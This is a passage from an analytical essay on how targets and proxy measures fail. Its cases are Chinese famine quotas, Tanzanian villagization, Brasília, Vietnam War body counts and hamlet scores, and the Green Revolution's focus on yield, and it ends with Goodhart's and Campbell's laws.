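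Neither remedy would have helped if the leaders refused to believe bad news. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of possible famine at a meeting at Lushan in July 1959, before that autumn's procurement. Many of his colleagues doubted that production had fallen, or blamed any trouble on lax enforcement of the collective system. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, and China became a net importer of grain. Until then peasants could not legally leave, trade or store food of their own, and the enforcement of these bans made a mistaken quota deadly. Amartya Sen's argument that democracies have stronger reasons to prevent famine concerns these political failures more than the way quotas were calculated.

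### Resettlement in Tanzania

Tanzania's government wanted to gather scattered farmers into villages where it could provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first President Julius Nyerere relied mainly on persuasion, but in 1973 he made living in a village compulsory, with a deadline of 1976. Scott estimates that officials moved at least five million people. The number of people in villages by the deadline was easy to count, and district officials could raise it without improving any farms.

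Officials often laid out the new houses in rows along a road. This made the villages easier to reach and supply, but it left many farmers a long walk from their fields. Guarding crops against animals became harder, and the farmers' knowledge of their old land was less useful on the new. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in the mid-1970s, but the import figures cannot measure the harm done by resettlement because there was also a severe drought.

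In some districts officials burned houses so that people would not go back to them. Coercion caused that harm, and a better measure of village life would not have reduced it. The ruling party had already dissolved the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of villages that farmers had organised largely for themselves, in 1969. The association could have shown officials how voluntary villages worked, and its members had the standing to object to compulsory ones.

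Scott presents the campaign as a high-modernist scheme. In later studies of Tanzanian villagization, Priya Lal and Leander Schneider emphasize improvisation and local agency more than a single plan. If they are right, haste explains some of what Scott attributes to faith in orderly design. The campaign would then be a weaker precedent for the dangers of planning, but still a good one for what happens when officials have to meet a head-count target by a fixed date.

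### Brasília and the planned plots of Tanzanian cities

Brazil built its new capital, Brasília, under an elected president and without violence on this scale, so not all of Scott's four conditions for full disaster were present. Lúcio Costa planned the city and Oscar Niemeyer designed its main buildings. They put housing, government offices and commerce in separate areas connected by fast roads, with the housing in large, similar apartment blocks. Such a plan lets an official calculate how many people each district will house and how much traffic each road will carry.

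The plan for Brasília left out the ordinary street. In *The Modernist City* (1989), the anthropologist James Holston describes residents who missed the street corners of older Brazilian cities, where people met by chance. Planners who treated a street mainly as a channel for traffic had no reason to provide for such meetings.

The plan for Brasília provided housing for government employees but not for the construction workers, whom officials expected to leave when the work was done. Many stayed, occupied land and demanded the right to live there. The authorities began to recognise settlements outside the planned city before the capital opened in 1960, and by 1980 about three-quarters of the population lived in places that the original plan had not provided for. Residents had corrected the omission by disobeying the plan, but many now lived far from their jobs, and the centre kept its order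 partly because poorer people lived elsewhere.

But planning a neighbourhood in advance can work well. Guy Michaels and colleagues, in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods* (2021), studied projects from the 1970s and 1980s in seven Tanzanian cities. Planners marked out plots and roads on empty land and provided basic services, and residents then built their own houses. The researchers used satellite images and surveys from the 2010s to compare these neighbourhoods with nearby ones that had also started out empty.

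Decades later the planned neighbourhoods were more orderly, with larger buildings and better access to roads, water and electricity. They had also attracted somewhat better-educated residents, but Michaels and colleagues judged the difference too small to explain the gap in housing. Planners had fixed the features that separate households struggle to arrange, such as a continuous road, and left the size, design and use of each house to the households, who could alter them later. A family that misjudged its needs could add a room, whereas a resident of Brasília who wanted a corner shop below the apartment had to get the city plan changed.

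The same projects also brought roads and services to settlements where people had already built. Michaels and colleagues had no close comparison for these areas, but housing there seemed no better than in the unplanned neighbourhoods, and perhaps worse. Timing may be part of the reason, since a road is easy to lay out on empty land, but in a crowded settlement someone has to give up part of a house to make room for it.

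## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy on 15 October 1971 in "The New Odds", a marketing conference speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York. A month later he made the same argument in the trade magazine *Sales Management*. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the fallacy's four steps. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich accepted. The second is to disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. The third is to presume that whatever is hard to measure is unimportant ("This is blindness"), and the fourth is to say that it does not exist ("This is suicide").

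Many retellings attach the speech to Vietnam, and some add that Yankelovich blamed the fallacy for the American defeat. He could hardly have done so in 1971, when American troops were still fighting and the fall of Saigon was more than three years away. His own example came from Ford, where McNamara was an executive and briefly president before joining the government. Jono relates in *The McNamara Fallacy* that Yankelovich had shown Ford research on who bought small cars and what the cars meant to people. Ford kept the demographic figures, which mattered less, and discarded the findings about meaning. Yankelovich also credited McNamara's methods with successes in both government and business, and thought the fallacy threatened many parts of American life. The passages people usually quote do not mention the war. He therefore seems to have been thinking first of Ford and second of a general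 habit of management.

Yankelovich was not against numbers. He was a pollster, and he had measured trust in business, which is an intangible. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech to the same club in which he reported the results. The share of the public who were confident that companies balanced profit with service fell from an average of 56 per cent in the years up to 1969 to 29 per cent in 1970.

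The best-known illustration of his second step comes from Vietnam. Early in 1962 McNamara was drawing up a list of indicators for the war, and Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told him to add an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it and remarked sarcastically that Lansdale could not measure it. The story comes from a 2008 memoir by Rufus Phillips, a colleague of Lansdale's, so the details may have been embellished over time. By the end of the 1960s, however, the American command was regularly surveying rural opinion.

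### The crossover point

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation on how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam, contrasts the war with Normandy in 1944. American commanders in Normandy could judge their progress by the ground they had taken, but officers in Vietnam needed another measure. The United States was defending South Vietnam's government against North Vietnamese troops and southern communist forces, the Vietcong. There was no front line, and holding a piece of ground for a week was little evidence of progress.

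At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, several goals for the year. They wanted more of the population living in secure areas and fewer places where the Vietcong could keep bases. They also wanted him to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland pursued attrition first and pacification (securing villages and building support for the government) afterwards.

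The strategy of attrition aimed to push the enemy past the "crossover point," where he would lose men faster than recruits and arrivals from the North could replace them. Suppose an army of 200,000 gains 8,000 men a month and loses 6,000, so it grows by 2,000 a month. If its losses rise to 10,000, it shrinks by 2,000 a month, but at that rate it would still last more than eight years. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point everywhere except the two northernmost provinces.

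Even an accurate body count would not have saved this plan. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the Americans were roughly right about how many soldiers they were killing but badly misjudged how many deaths the North would accept and how far it could control its losses by declining to fight. Replacements and losses both depended partly on Hanoi's decisions, but the plan treated them as limits on what Hanoi could do.

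McNamara had received this objection by May 1967. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told him that the enemy started the shooting in more than 90 per cent of company-sized firefights. Enthoven concluded that communist commanders could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the United States sent. He was the sort of quantitative analyst McNamara had brought into government, and he had used counting to show that the strategy would not work.

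Westmoreland had already tried the plan in Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, which aimed to destroy the Vietcong's 9th Division north-west of Saigon so that pacification could begin there. According to Daddis, the operation used 21 infantry battalions, 24 artillery batteries, nearly 8,900 tons of supplies delivered by air, more than 1,600 sorties and 12,000 tons of bombs. The American general in charge was very pleased with the results. But the 9th Division was fighting again the following spring, and the Vietcong's political organisation in the villages, which Daddis says the Americans overlooked, did not depend on the division. In *No Sure Victory*, a review of the book that grew out of Daddis's dissertation, Crane (2012) describes the army's general error as mistaking effort for progress.

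### How officers produced the count

The people who supplied the body count had a stake in it. Askonas explains that officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months. Building roads or winning support for a government takes much longer, so an officer who worked hard at either would probably leave before he had results to show the superior who reviewed his performance. But he could raise the body count within weeks by looking for a fight.

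Some units inflated their body counts by counting the same bodies twice. When the army surveyed its own professional standards in 1970, junior officers described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough. "Nobody out there believes the body count" was the typical reply from young combat officers. Goodhart's law describes this inflation, which misled headquarters, but it seems too mild a name for the rest of what happened, because the measure also helped to get civilians killed. In areas that the army had declared free-fire zones, soldiers assumed that anyone they killed was an enemy. Philip Caputo, a former marine officer, remembered the working rule as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." A unit could therefore follow the rules, report truthfully how many people it had killed, and still count farmers as guerrillas.

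Operation Speedy Express is the case that critics cite most. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division swept the densely populated Mekong Delta under Major General Julian Ewell, an enthusiast for body counts. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but only 748 weapons, or nearly fifteen bodies for every weapon. It said that many guerrillas were unarmed, and that it killed many others at night or from the air, where nobody could search the ground. That may account for part of the gap. An army inspector general put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000.

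Officials who worked on pacification in the delta were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. But Ewell's superiors promoted him, and General Creighton Abrams gave him the higher command. Abrams had replaced Westmoreland by then and was known for understanding the political side of the war better than Westmoreland did. The incentives therefore persisted after Westmoreland, whom most people blame for them, had been replaced.

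Many of the army's generals distrusted the figures. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, surveyed 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Sixty-one per cent said that the body count was "often inflated". Newspapers have since reported that 61 per cent called it "grossly exaggerated", but that phrase came from one respondent's comment, not from the survey question. The answer "often inflated" doesn't show how large the errors were. The generals were also looking back on a lost war, and it was more comfortable to blame a bad reporting system than their own strategy. Still, they were admitting that units under their own command had filed false reports, which few officers would do lightly.

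### What headquarters knew

Daddis disputes the conventional account that Westmoreland had no way other than body counts of telling whether he was winning, calling it an "inaccurate simplification". Askonas, who relies heavily on Daddis's work, makes the strongest case against it. Headquarters collected more than 180 measures, including enemy activity, the training of South Vietnamese troops and popular opinion, and its mainframe computers processed them day and night. Westmoreland knew how patrols collected their counts and did not depend on them. The largest share of the reported dead came from artillery and bombing, where Askonas thinks the assessments were more careful. He estimates that the overall total was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent.

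Askonas's last claim is hard to check. The official American total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 communist soldiers killed, but Defense Department officials believed the true figure was about 30 per cent lower, or roughly 660,000. Vietnam's government later counted 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, roughly a third of whom died outside combat. That leaves about 566,000 combat deaths, which would make the American total 68 per cent too high. But at least 300,000 more Vietnamese soldiers are still missing, and if they all died in combat, the American total is only about 10 per cent too high. Askonas may therefore be right, but only if most of the missing died in combat, and the comparison is inexact because the two counts cover different periods.

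A total body count could also be nearly right by accident, because it included civilians and double entries but missed soldiers killed by bombs in the jungle, where nobody went to look. These errors might not matter much for the attrition equation, but they matter a great deal if a general is using the same reports to decide which colonel deserves to command a brigade. The historian Christian Appy found that assessments after air strikes sometimes listed dead civilians as Vietcong, which casts doubt on the idea that bombing reports were especially careful.

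The revisionists are convincing on the number of indicators. The command had so much data that, according to Crane, its staff produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day, and officers on short assignments had no incentive to reduce the pile. But it lacked a strategy for the war, so it could not tell which figures to believe when they disagreed. Suppose that in one province more roads are open and more guerrillas have died, but fewer are defecting and village chiefs have started sleeping in the district town. Whether that province is improving depends on how the war is supposed to end, and more data will not settle it. This differs considerably from the fallacy Yankelovich described, because the command did try to measure the intangibles but did not know how to use the results.

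Headquarters also had a figure to protect, which makes it harder to accept that the trouble lay mainly in the field. The crossover calculation depended on the size of the enemy's army as well as its losses. In 1966 Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compared the military's estimate of about 280,000 with captured documents and records of defectors, and concluded that the true number was probably at least twice as high. Much of the gap concerned part-time village militia, whom the military wanted to leave out on the grounds that they were poorly armed and had little fighting value. This was reasonable in itself, since some of them were hardly soldiers.

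Leaving the militia out of estimates of enemy strength was less reasonable when the military also relied on the body count, because a militiaman excluded while alive could still be counted once he was dead. Subtracting such deaths from the estimate would make the enemy army appear to shrink. Commanders also worried about the press. In August 1967 Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that including the militia would give a total of 420,000 or more, compared with the 299,000 reporters already had, and warned that they would draw gloomy conclusions. The official estimate that autumn followed the military's lower numbers.

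In January 1968 communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They suffered heavy losses, but the scale of the attack shocked American voters who had heard that the enemy was running out of men. The intelligence agencies then moved their estimate of enemy strength towards the CIA's. The quarrel resurfaced in 1982, when the television network CBS accused Westmoreland of conspiring to hide the enemy's numbers. He sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985 before a verdict, so no court decided whether he had deceived anyone or honestly preferred a narrower definition of the enemy.

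### Turning advisers' answers into grades

From 1967, American district advisers measured pacification through the Hamlet Evaluation System, grading every hamlet they could assess from A (secure) to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Vietcong control. In the first version, an adviser scored eighteen indicators, half on security and half on development, and the system averaged the scores. A hamlet with a new school and a clinic could therefore receive a respectable grade even if a guerrilla tax collector visited every night.

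Crane notes that the hamlet scores depended on the judgement of just over 250 advisers, most of whom knew little of the language or culture. Each adviser covered an average of nearly fifty of the roughly 12,000 hamlets, and had to rely on local officials' reports for many of them. One frustrated officer wished "people's ears would light up" when the Americans had won them over. At the end of 1967, weeks before the Tet Offensive, about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in areas the system rated relatively secure.

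Around 1970 a new version was designed to take the adviser's opinion out of the grade. He now answered a long list of questions that were more factual (had armed guerrillas entered the hamlet this month? did the village chief sleep there?), and a computer in Saigon calculated the grade using Bayes' rule. The designers had estimated how common each answer would be in hamlets of each grade. If, to use invented numbers, guerrillas visit 60 per cent of D hamlets in a given month and 5 per cent of B hamlets, a reported visit multiplies the odds of D against B by twelve. The computer combined many such answers into scores on a five-point scale and rounded them to whole numbers. Advisers did not have the formula, so they could not easily aim for a particular grade.

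### What the rounding revealed about bombing

Forty-odd years later, the rounding of the security scores helped economists study the effects of bombing. American planners consulted the rounded grades when they chose targets for air strikes, and a hamlet with a worse grade was more likely to be bombed. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin reconstructed the formula and recalculated the scores before rounding. A hamlet at 2.49 and another at 2.51 were practically identical, but planners saw only a 2 and a 3. Near the threshold, luck nearly decided which of two similar hamlets was bombed. Comparing these hamlets avoids the usual problem with studies of bombing, which is that air forces bomb places where the enemy is already strong.

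Dell and Querubin found that bombing made matters worse by the Americans' own standards. Going from no air strikes to the average number raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by about 27 percentage points. Across all hamlets, the average was 38 per cent. Vietcong political activity and attacks also increased, local government weakened, and people took less part in non-communist civic organisations.

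Bombing a hamlet made it less secure, which lowered its next grade and made another strike more likely. Anyone reading the grades would have seen a resistant hamlet that apparently needed more bombing. The people who lived there could do very little about this, and they had no vote in the American elections that worried the planners' superiors.

The same study also compares hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions and finds weaker evidence for the same conclusion. To the north, the US Marines put more effort into small teams that lived in villages, while to the south the army relied more on firepower. Attacks were more frequent on the army's side, and opinions of the Americans were worse. The two services differed in other ways too, so the study presents the effect of firepower here as only plausible. The rounding result is stronger, but strictly, it applies only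 to hamlets near a threshold, and a heavily contested hamlet well below one might have responded differently. It also depends on the advisers' answers, though errors in those answers could explain it only if they changed abruptly at a threshold the advisers could not see.

The army's own computers therefore held evidence that the bombing was failing while it went on. Two psychologists had already published a method for analyzing such data in 1960, when they studied the effects of scholarships on students who just qualified for them. An analyst with access to the formula could have saved the unrounded scores and compared what happened in hamlets just above and just below the cutoff. The system's users wanted to know where the war was going badly, and apparently nobody used it to check whether the response was working.

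### McNamara's doubts

McNamara stopped trusting the figures sooner than his reputation suggests. Philip and William Taubman's biography, *McNamara at War* (2025), describes him as far more doubtful in private than in public. Some of the evidence has been available for years. Daddis opens with a White House meeting on 18 December 1965, at which Johnson asked whether there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." Less than two months later, in Honolulu, he helped set the goal of inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could replace them.

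McNamara stopped trusting the numbers, which makes him an awkward example of the fallacy named after him. Someone who believed that what isn't measured doesn't exist would be expected to keep trusting them. He told a Senate committee in August 1967 that bombing the North could not cut off the small quantity of supplies communist forces in the South needed, and in November he advised Johnson to stop the bombing and send no more troops. Johnson did neither at the time. McNamara left the Pentagon in February 1968 and said almost nothing in public about the war until 1995, when he published a memoir admitting that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong".

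## The Green Revolution and the pursuit of crop yield

While American commanders were counting enemy dead in Vietnam, the United States was also supporting research on better rice, and both efforts were partly motivated by fear of communism in Asia. In *Two Blades of Grass*, the economists Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) write that worries about peasant revolutions and hunger drove the research behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and other crops through the developing world from the mid-1960s. Its main target was yield, the weight of grain harvested per hectare. Yield was as narrow a measure as timber volume or procured grain, but pursuing it did a great deal of good.

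### Short plants that could use more fertilizer

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. If a farmer gives them a lot of nitrogen, the stems lengthen and the ears grow heavy until the plants fall over, which spoils much of the grain. Breeders solved this with genes that keep the stem short. *Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* (Debnath, Dey and colleagues, 2023) explains that plants with these genes also put more of the products of photosynthesis into their grain. A short plant can therefore turn a lot of fertilizer into grain and stay upright.

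Brainerd and Menon (2014) write in *Seasonal effects of water quality* that high-yielding seeds can produce two to four times as much as indigenous ones but need more fertilizer and water. The high-yielding varieties also ripen sooner, so some farmers can grow two crops a year.

The American breeder Norman Borlaug wanted wheat that would grow almost anywhere. In Mexico he raised alternate generations at two sites with different climates and day lengths, and kept the plants that did well at both. Rice breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), founded in the Philippines in 1960, made more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's entire national programme made a few dozen. One of IRRI's first crosses produced IR8, which farmers planted across Asia.

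Yield became the target partly because India, like many poor countries, had little spare land and a recent memory of famine. The Bengal famine of 1943 had killed between two and four million people, and India still depended on imported grain in the 1960s. Yield also suited the breeders' work because a scientist in any country can compare two varieties by weighing the grain from each plot. Yield was never their only aim; they also bred for resistance to pests and disease and for grain quality, as von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020) note in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*.

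### Higher incomes and fewer infant deaths

It is hard to tell how much the new seeds helped, because the countries that adopted them fastest may have been improving anyway. Gollin and his co-authors first checked, across 90 developing countries, whether each crop's yields began to climb when its new varieties came out. High-yielding wheat and rice arrived early, whereas improved cassava and sorghum came later and made less difference. The economists then used the mix of crops that each country grew before the Green Revolution to predict how much it stood to gain. A country that grew mostly wheat would gain more, and sooner, than one that grew mostly cassava, regardless of how well either was governed.

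By one estimate, the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per person 17 per cent lower in 2010 and added 223 million people to the developing world, because higher yields reduced birth rates. Higher yields also tended to reduce the amount of land farmed, although many people had feared they would encourage farmers to clear forests.

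The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate. Countries that grow wheat differ from countries that grow cassava in other ways that could affect their economic growth, and von der Goltz and colleagues cite a study with a similar design that found no evidence of a gain in national income. Gollin also discloses that he wrote early drafts while serving on a panel of CGIAR, the research consortium that oversaw the development of many of the varieties.

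Infant mortality is closer to the programme's purpose. Von der Goltz and colleagues used surveys in which mothers in 37 countries reported the births and any deaths of about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000. Nobody had recorded which seeds each village planted, so the researchers predicted this from maps of local crops and national adoption figures. In northern Nigeria, for example, the main crop was millet, and improved millet did not arrive until the 1980s, so the researchers assumed that villages there benefited late. They checked whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend where the new seeds were predicted to spread faster.

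They estimate that the seeds reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18 to 8 per cent over the whole period, so the seeds would account for between a quarter and a half of the decline. The result held when they compared only siblings, and a separate study of Indian districts gave similar estimates. The benefit was clear for boys, but for girls it was smaller and could have been due to chance, except in countries where girls went to school nearly as often as boys. This suggests some families spent their gains mainly on their sons.

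UC San Diego's press release about the study, *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, converts these percentages into three to six million infant deaths averted each year by 2000. This estimate is rougher than the percentages, which are based on data from rural mothers who had never moved.

The gains were also uneven. *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) found that consumers generally benefited from cheaper food, but farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than their prices. Farmers whose crops had no improved varieties could earn less from the same harvest.

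### How much India owed to the seeds

The popular story of the Green Revolution centres on India, where Borlaug's wheat is said to have arrived just in time to prevent mass starvation. Brainerd and Menon report that India's harvests grew sharply between 1960 and 1990, wheat from 10 to 55 million tons and rice from 32 to 74 million.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, reviewing new histories of the period in 2019, argued that India's total food production grew no faster after the seeds arrived than before. He also thought India had imported so much American wheat because it was cheap and Indian policy favoured industry, not because the country couldn't feed itself. The seeds arrived during two years of severe drought, so any comparison that starts in 1966 counts the recovery from drought as an effect of the seeds.

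Part of the growth in India's wheat harvest came from switching crops. Wheat yields roughly tripled between 1960 and 2000, but the harvest had already grown more than fivefold by 1990, so farmers must have planted much more land with wheat. Some of that land had previously grown other food. Stone's argument about Indian totals weakens the claim that the seeds alone saved India from famine, but it does not overturn the international results, which compare crops and villages and do not depend on India's trend.

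Kapil Subramanian's 2015 doctoral thesis gave more of the credit to irrigation, especially private tube wells. The effect of irrigation is hard to separate from that of the seeds, because the new varieties were very sensitive to the timing of irrigation, as the economist Sheetal Sekhri explains in the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024). When they arrived in 1966, production accelerated most in districts with plenty of groundwater. Shah (2021), in *Water and Agricultural Transformation*, calls the Green Revolution a "package deal". The estimate of 44 per cent is best read that way too, since it includes the effect of the extra fertilizer and water that farmers used because they had the new seeds. For Latin America, IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of farming research, attributes 36 per cent of the increase to improved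 varieties and the rest to other inputs.

Marci Baranski's *The Globalization of Wheat* (2022) criticizes the ideal of wide adaptation, arguing that breeders tested their wheat mostly on well-watered and well-fertilized plots, so the varieties they called widely adapted suited farmers who could afford the same water and fertilizer. The uneven gains that Evenson and Gollin found are consistent with this.

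The activist Vandana Shiva objected to yield itself as a measure in *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991). She preferred to call the seeds "high-response" varieties, because they lost much of their advantage without fertilizer and water. She also pointed out that grain yield leaves out the straw farmers fed to their animals and the pulses and oilseeds they used to grow alongside their cereals. Both are good criticisms. Her further claim, that the Green Revolution helped cause the violence in Punjab in the 1980s, is much harder to establish because the conflict also had religious and political causes.

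Evenson and Gollin, quoted in Mantell (2003), respond to environmental critics that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" would have fed a fast-growing population with less damage. Janata Weekly's *Myths About the Green Revolution* describes Indian planners who thought chemical fertilizer too expensive and wanted to make more use of rural labour and organic manure. It raises the question of what this alternative might have achieved with the same funding and research. Nobody knows, because no government tried it on that scale. But the policy that governments did adopt probably saved millions of children, so its critics bear a heavy burden of proof.

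### Water and chemicals

Groundwater is the best-documented loss. Matthew Rodell, Isabella Velicogna and James Famiglietti (2009) used satellite measurements of small changes in gravity to estimate that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. According to recent official assessments, Punjab pumps more than one and a half times as much each year as its aquifers can sustain. Yield figures don't reflect this loss, because a ton of rice counts the same whether the water came from this year's rain or from an aquifer that took centuries to fill. In 2011, 45 years after the seeds arrived, Sekhri wrote in *Missing Water* that little was still known about the cost of depletion. *Arsenic and Water*, a working paper, also links the pumping to contamination of deep groundwater.

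Punjab's farmers can see the water in their wells falling, but subsidies give them little reason to pump less. The state has given them free electricity for most of the time since 1997, and the national government buys their rice and wheat at guaranteed prices. A farmer who switched to a crop that needs less water would lose an assured buyer and save nothing on pumping. This is a form of blocked correction, because farmers are paid to continue the harm they could end and can vote against politicians who try to cut the subsidies.

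In 2009 Punjab banned farmers from transplanting rice before the middle of June, so that the crop would depend more on the monsoon. The rule was a real correction, but it did not account for the effect of a later harvest, which pushed the burning of rice straw towards November, when the smoke disperses poorly.

Fertilizer use has grown even faster than irrigation. Shah reports that India used two million tonnes of fertilizer in 1970–71 and more than 27 million in 2018–19. The government subsidizes fertilizer heavily, and Brainerd and Menon cite researchers who blame the subsidies for overuse. Since 2010 the subsidy has favoured urea over phosphate and potash, which encourages farmers to apply too much nitrogen and too little phosphate and potash.

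Some of the fertilizer washes into rivers and wells. Brainerd and Menon used regional differences in planting seasons to study its effect on infants. Farmers in northern India sow wheat in winter, while farmers in the south and east mostly sow rice in summer, and both apply fertilizer early in the season. Children conceived in the same month but in different states may therefore have had very different exposure. The researchers estimate that a 10 per cent rise in agrichemicals in the water during the month of conception raised infant mortality by 4.64 per cent, which would take a rate of 7.4 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. Most of the extra deaths came in the first month of life.

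This finding is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers knew only which state each child lived in, and some Indian states have more people than most countries. The direct association, estimated without the planting calendar, was smaller and not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to errors in measuring the pollution. Women also do much of the farm work, so mothers may have absorbed chemicals in the fields as well as from the water.

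Even if the estimate is right, it does not cancel the gain in infant survival. Von der Goltz and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that came with the new seeds in a given place, which would include local pollution but not harm to people downstream. India could have had more of the gain and reduced the harm, but its Water Act of 1974 dealt mainly with factories and sewage, and officials enforced it weakly.

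### Pulses, millets and minerals

Before the Green Revolution, many Indians ate millets, sorghum and barley. Rice and wheat largely replaced them, partly because government ration shops sold both cheaply. *From Blessing to Burden*, a job-market paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares districts where the climate favored large gains from the new seeds with districts that had less to gain. The first group came to grow fewer lentils and millets, and the food available there contained less protein and fewer micronutrients. People exposed to the change in early childhood tend to be shorter and have more metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease. Part of the height difference could instead reflect better survival, if the new seeds kept alive frail infants who grew up to be short adults.

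In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) looked for effects in later life by comparing men born before and after the seeds arrived in 1966, in districts with more and less groundwater. In districts where the Green Revolution advanced fastest, diabetes was more common among men born after the seeds arrived, particularly where rice became the staple. They found no such effect in women, possibly because women tend to develop the disease later.

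Sekhri and Shastry call the evidence that diet was responsible "suggestive", which seems right, because the same districts also grew richer, and richer people may do less physical work and eat more of everything. These men were born decades before anyone could have seen the harm in a survey, and that delay makes the question hard to settle and would have made the harm hard to prevent.

Newer varieties of grain also contained less zinc and iron. Debnath and colleagues tested 16 rice and 18 wheat varieties, each of which Indian farmers had planted on at least five million hectares. Rice released in the 2000s had 33 per cent less zinc and 30 per cent less iron than rice released in the 1960s. In wheat released in the 2010s, zinc was down by 27 per cent and iron by 19 per cent. Someone eating the newer rice would need to eat almost 50 per cent more to get the same zinc. The paper's abstract gives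 slightly different figures for iron in rice and zinc in wheat, apparently by mistake, and the economist Jayati Ghosh (2024) repeats them in an essay against agribusiness. She also cites a 1,493 per cent rise in the arsenic content of rice, although arsenic in wheat fell by about half.

Researchers often attribute such declines to dilution, in which a plant that makes more starch spreads the same minerals through more grain. Dilution could explain the decline in wheat, but the newer rice varieties did not yield significantly more than the older ones. Breeders may have lost useful traits that they were not selecting for. The comparison begins with varieties from the 1960s that were already high-yielding, so it cannot show what happened when farmers first gave up traditional seeds.

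Studies from other countries give partial support. *Iron Content of Wheat and Rice in Australia*, a 2024 review, found that wheat contained 40 to 50 micrograms of iron per gram from the 1930s to the 1970s, and mostly between 25 and 45 after short-stemmed varieties arrived. Iron in rice was fairly steady. *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* (Bai, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a significant decline in the protein content of Chinese rice, wheat and maize since 1980. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the harvest year explained very little of the variation, and average protein in rice and wheat was higher in 2020–24 than in 1980–84, after peaking in between.

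### Why yield was a good target, and for how long

Yield worked well as a proxy in the 1960s because many people urgently needed more food. Almost any extra grain helps a family that is short of calories and makes its children more likely to survive. As hunger eased, more grain did less for people's health, and the protein, minerals and variety that yield leaves out became relatively more important. Nobody had to game yield for it to become a worse proxy. People needed each extra ton of wheat less, but the subsidies continued to reward it.

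The farmers could also check the result for themselves. A farmer who tried a new seed saw how many sacks he filled and could go back to his old seed if he was disappointed, whereas an official on a collective farm could report grain that did not exist. According to IAASTD, farmers in sub-Saharan Africa did not take up the modern varieties released there in the 1960s and 1970s, some of which lacked the taste or texture people wanted, while others were less well adapted than the traditional ones. Where a variety succeeded, farmers could save the seed and sell or give it to their neighbours, because public institutes had bred it and nobody owned it.

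Breeders had good reason to respond to such failures. When insects and disease attacked IR8, IRRI released more resistant varieties. Donors set up new institutes in Nigeria and Colombia to work on other crops and climates. Uniformity was still a risk because single varieties covered millions of hectares, but there were many breeding programmes and farmers had alternatives.

These checks worked best on faults that a farmer could notice within a season or two. They did much less to protect shared aquifers, because a farmer who pumps less mostly leaves more water for his neighbours, and they did nothing about a shortage of zinc, which nobody can see or taste. The loss of minerals may be the easiest of these problems to fix. India already has programmes to breed pearl millet and finger millet with more iron and zinc, though most people still prefer rice and wheat. Debnath and colleagues want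 breeders to test the nutrient content of every new rice and wheat variety before releasing it.

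## Models of effort aimed at an incomplete measure, 1975 to 2026

Pursuing crop yield worked well for years, but body counts never helped the American army much as a target. In the mid-1970s, three writers in different fields explained why a measure can fail once people act on it, and later writers expressed parts of those explanations mathematically.

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, argues that an organisation that rewards one kind of behaviour while wanting another will tend to get the behaviour it rewards. At a conference in Sydney the same year, Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was talking about the money supply, which central banks had targeted because it seemed to help predict the rest of the economy. Such relationships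 were bound to weaken in the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but they broke down most severely for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that he meant the remark as a humorous, throwaway line.

The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), writing about social statistics, held that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably preceded Goodhart. Campbell's claim also differs from Goodhart's, because the statistical regularity Goodhart described can collapse without anyone cheating.

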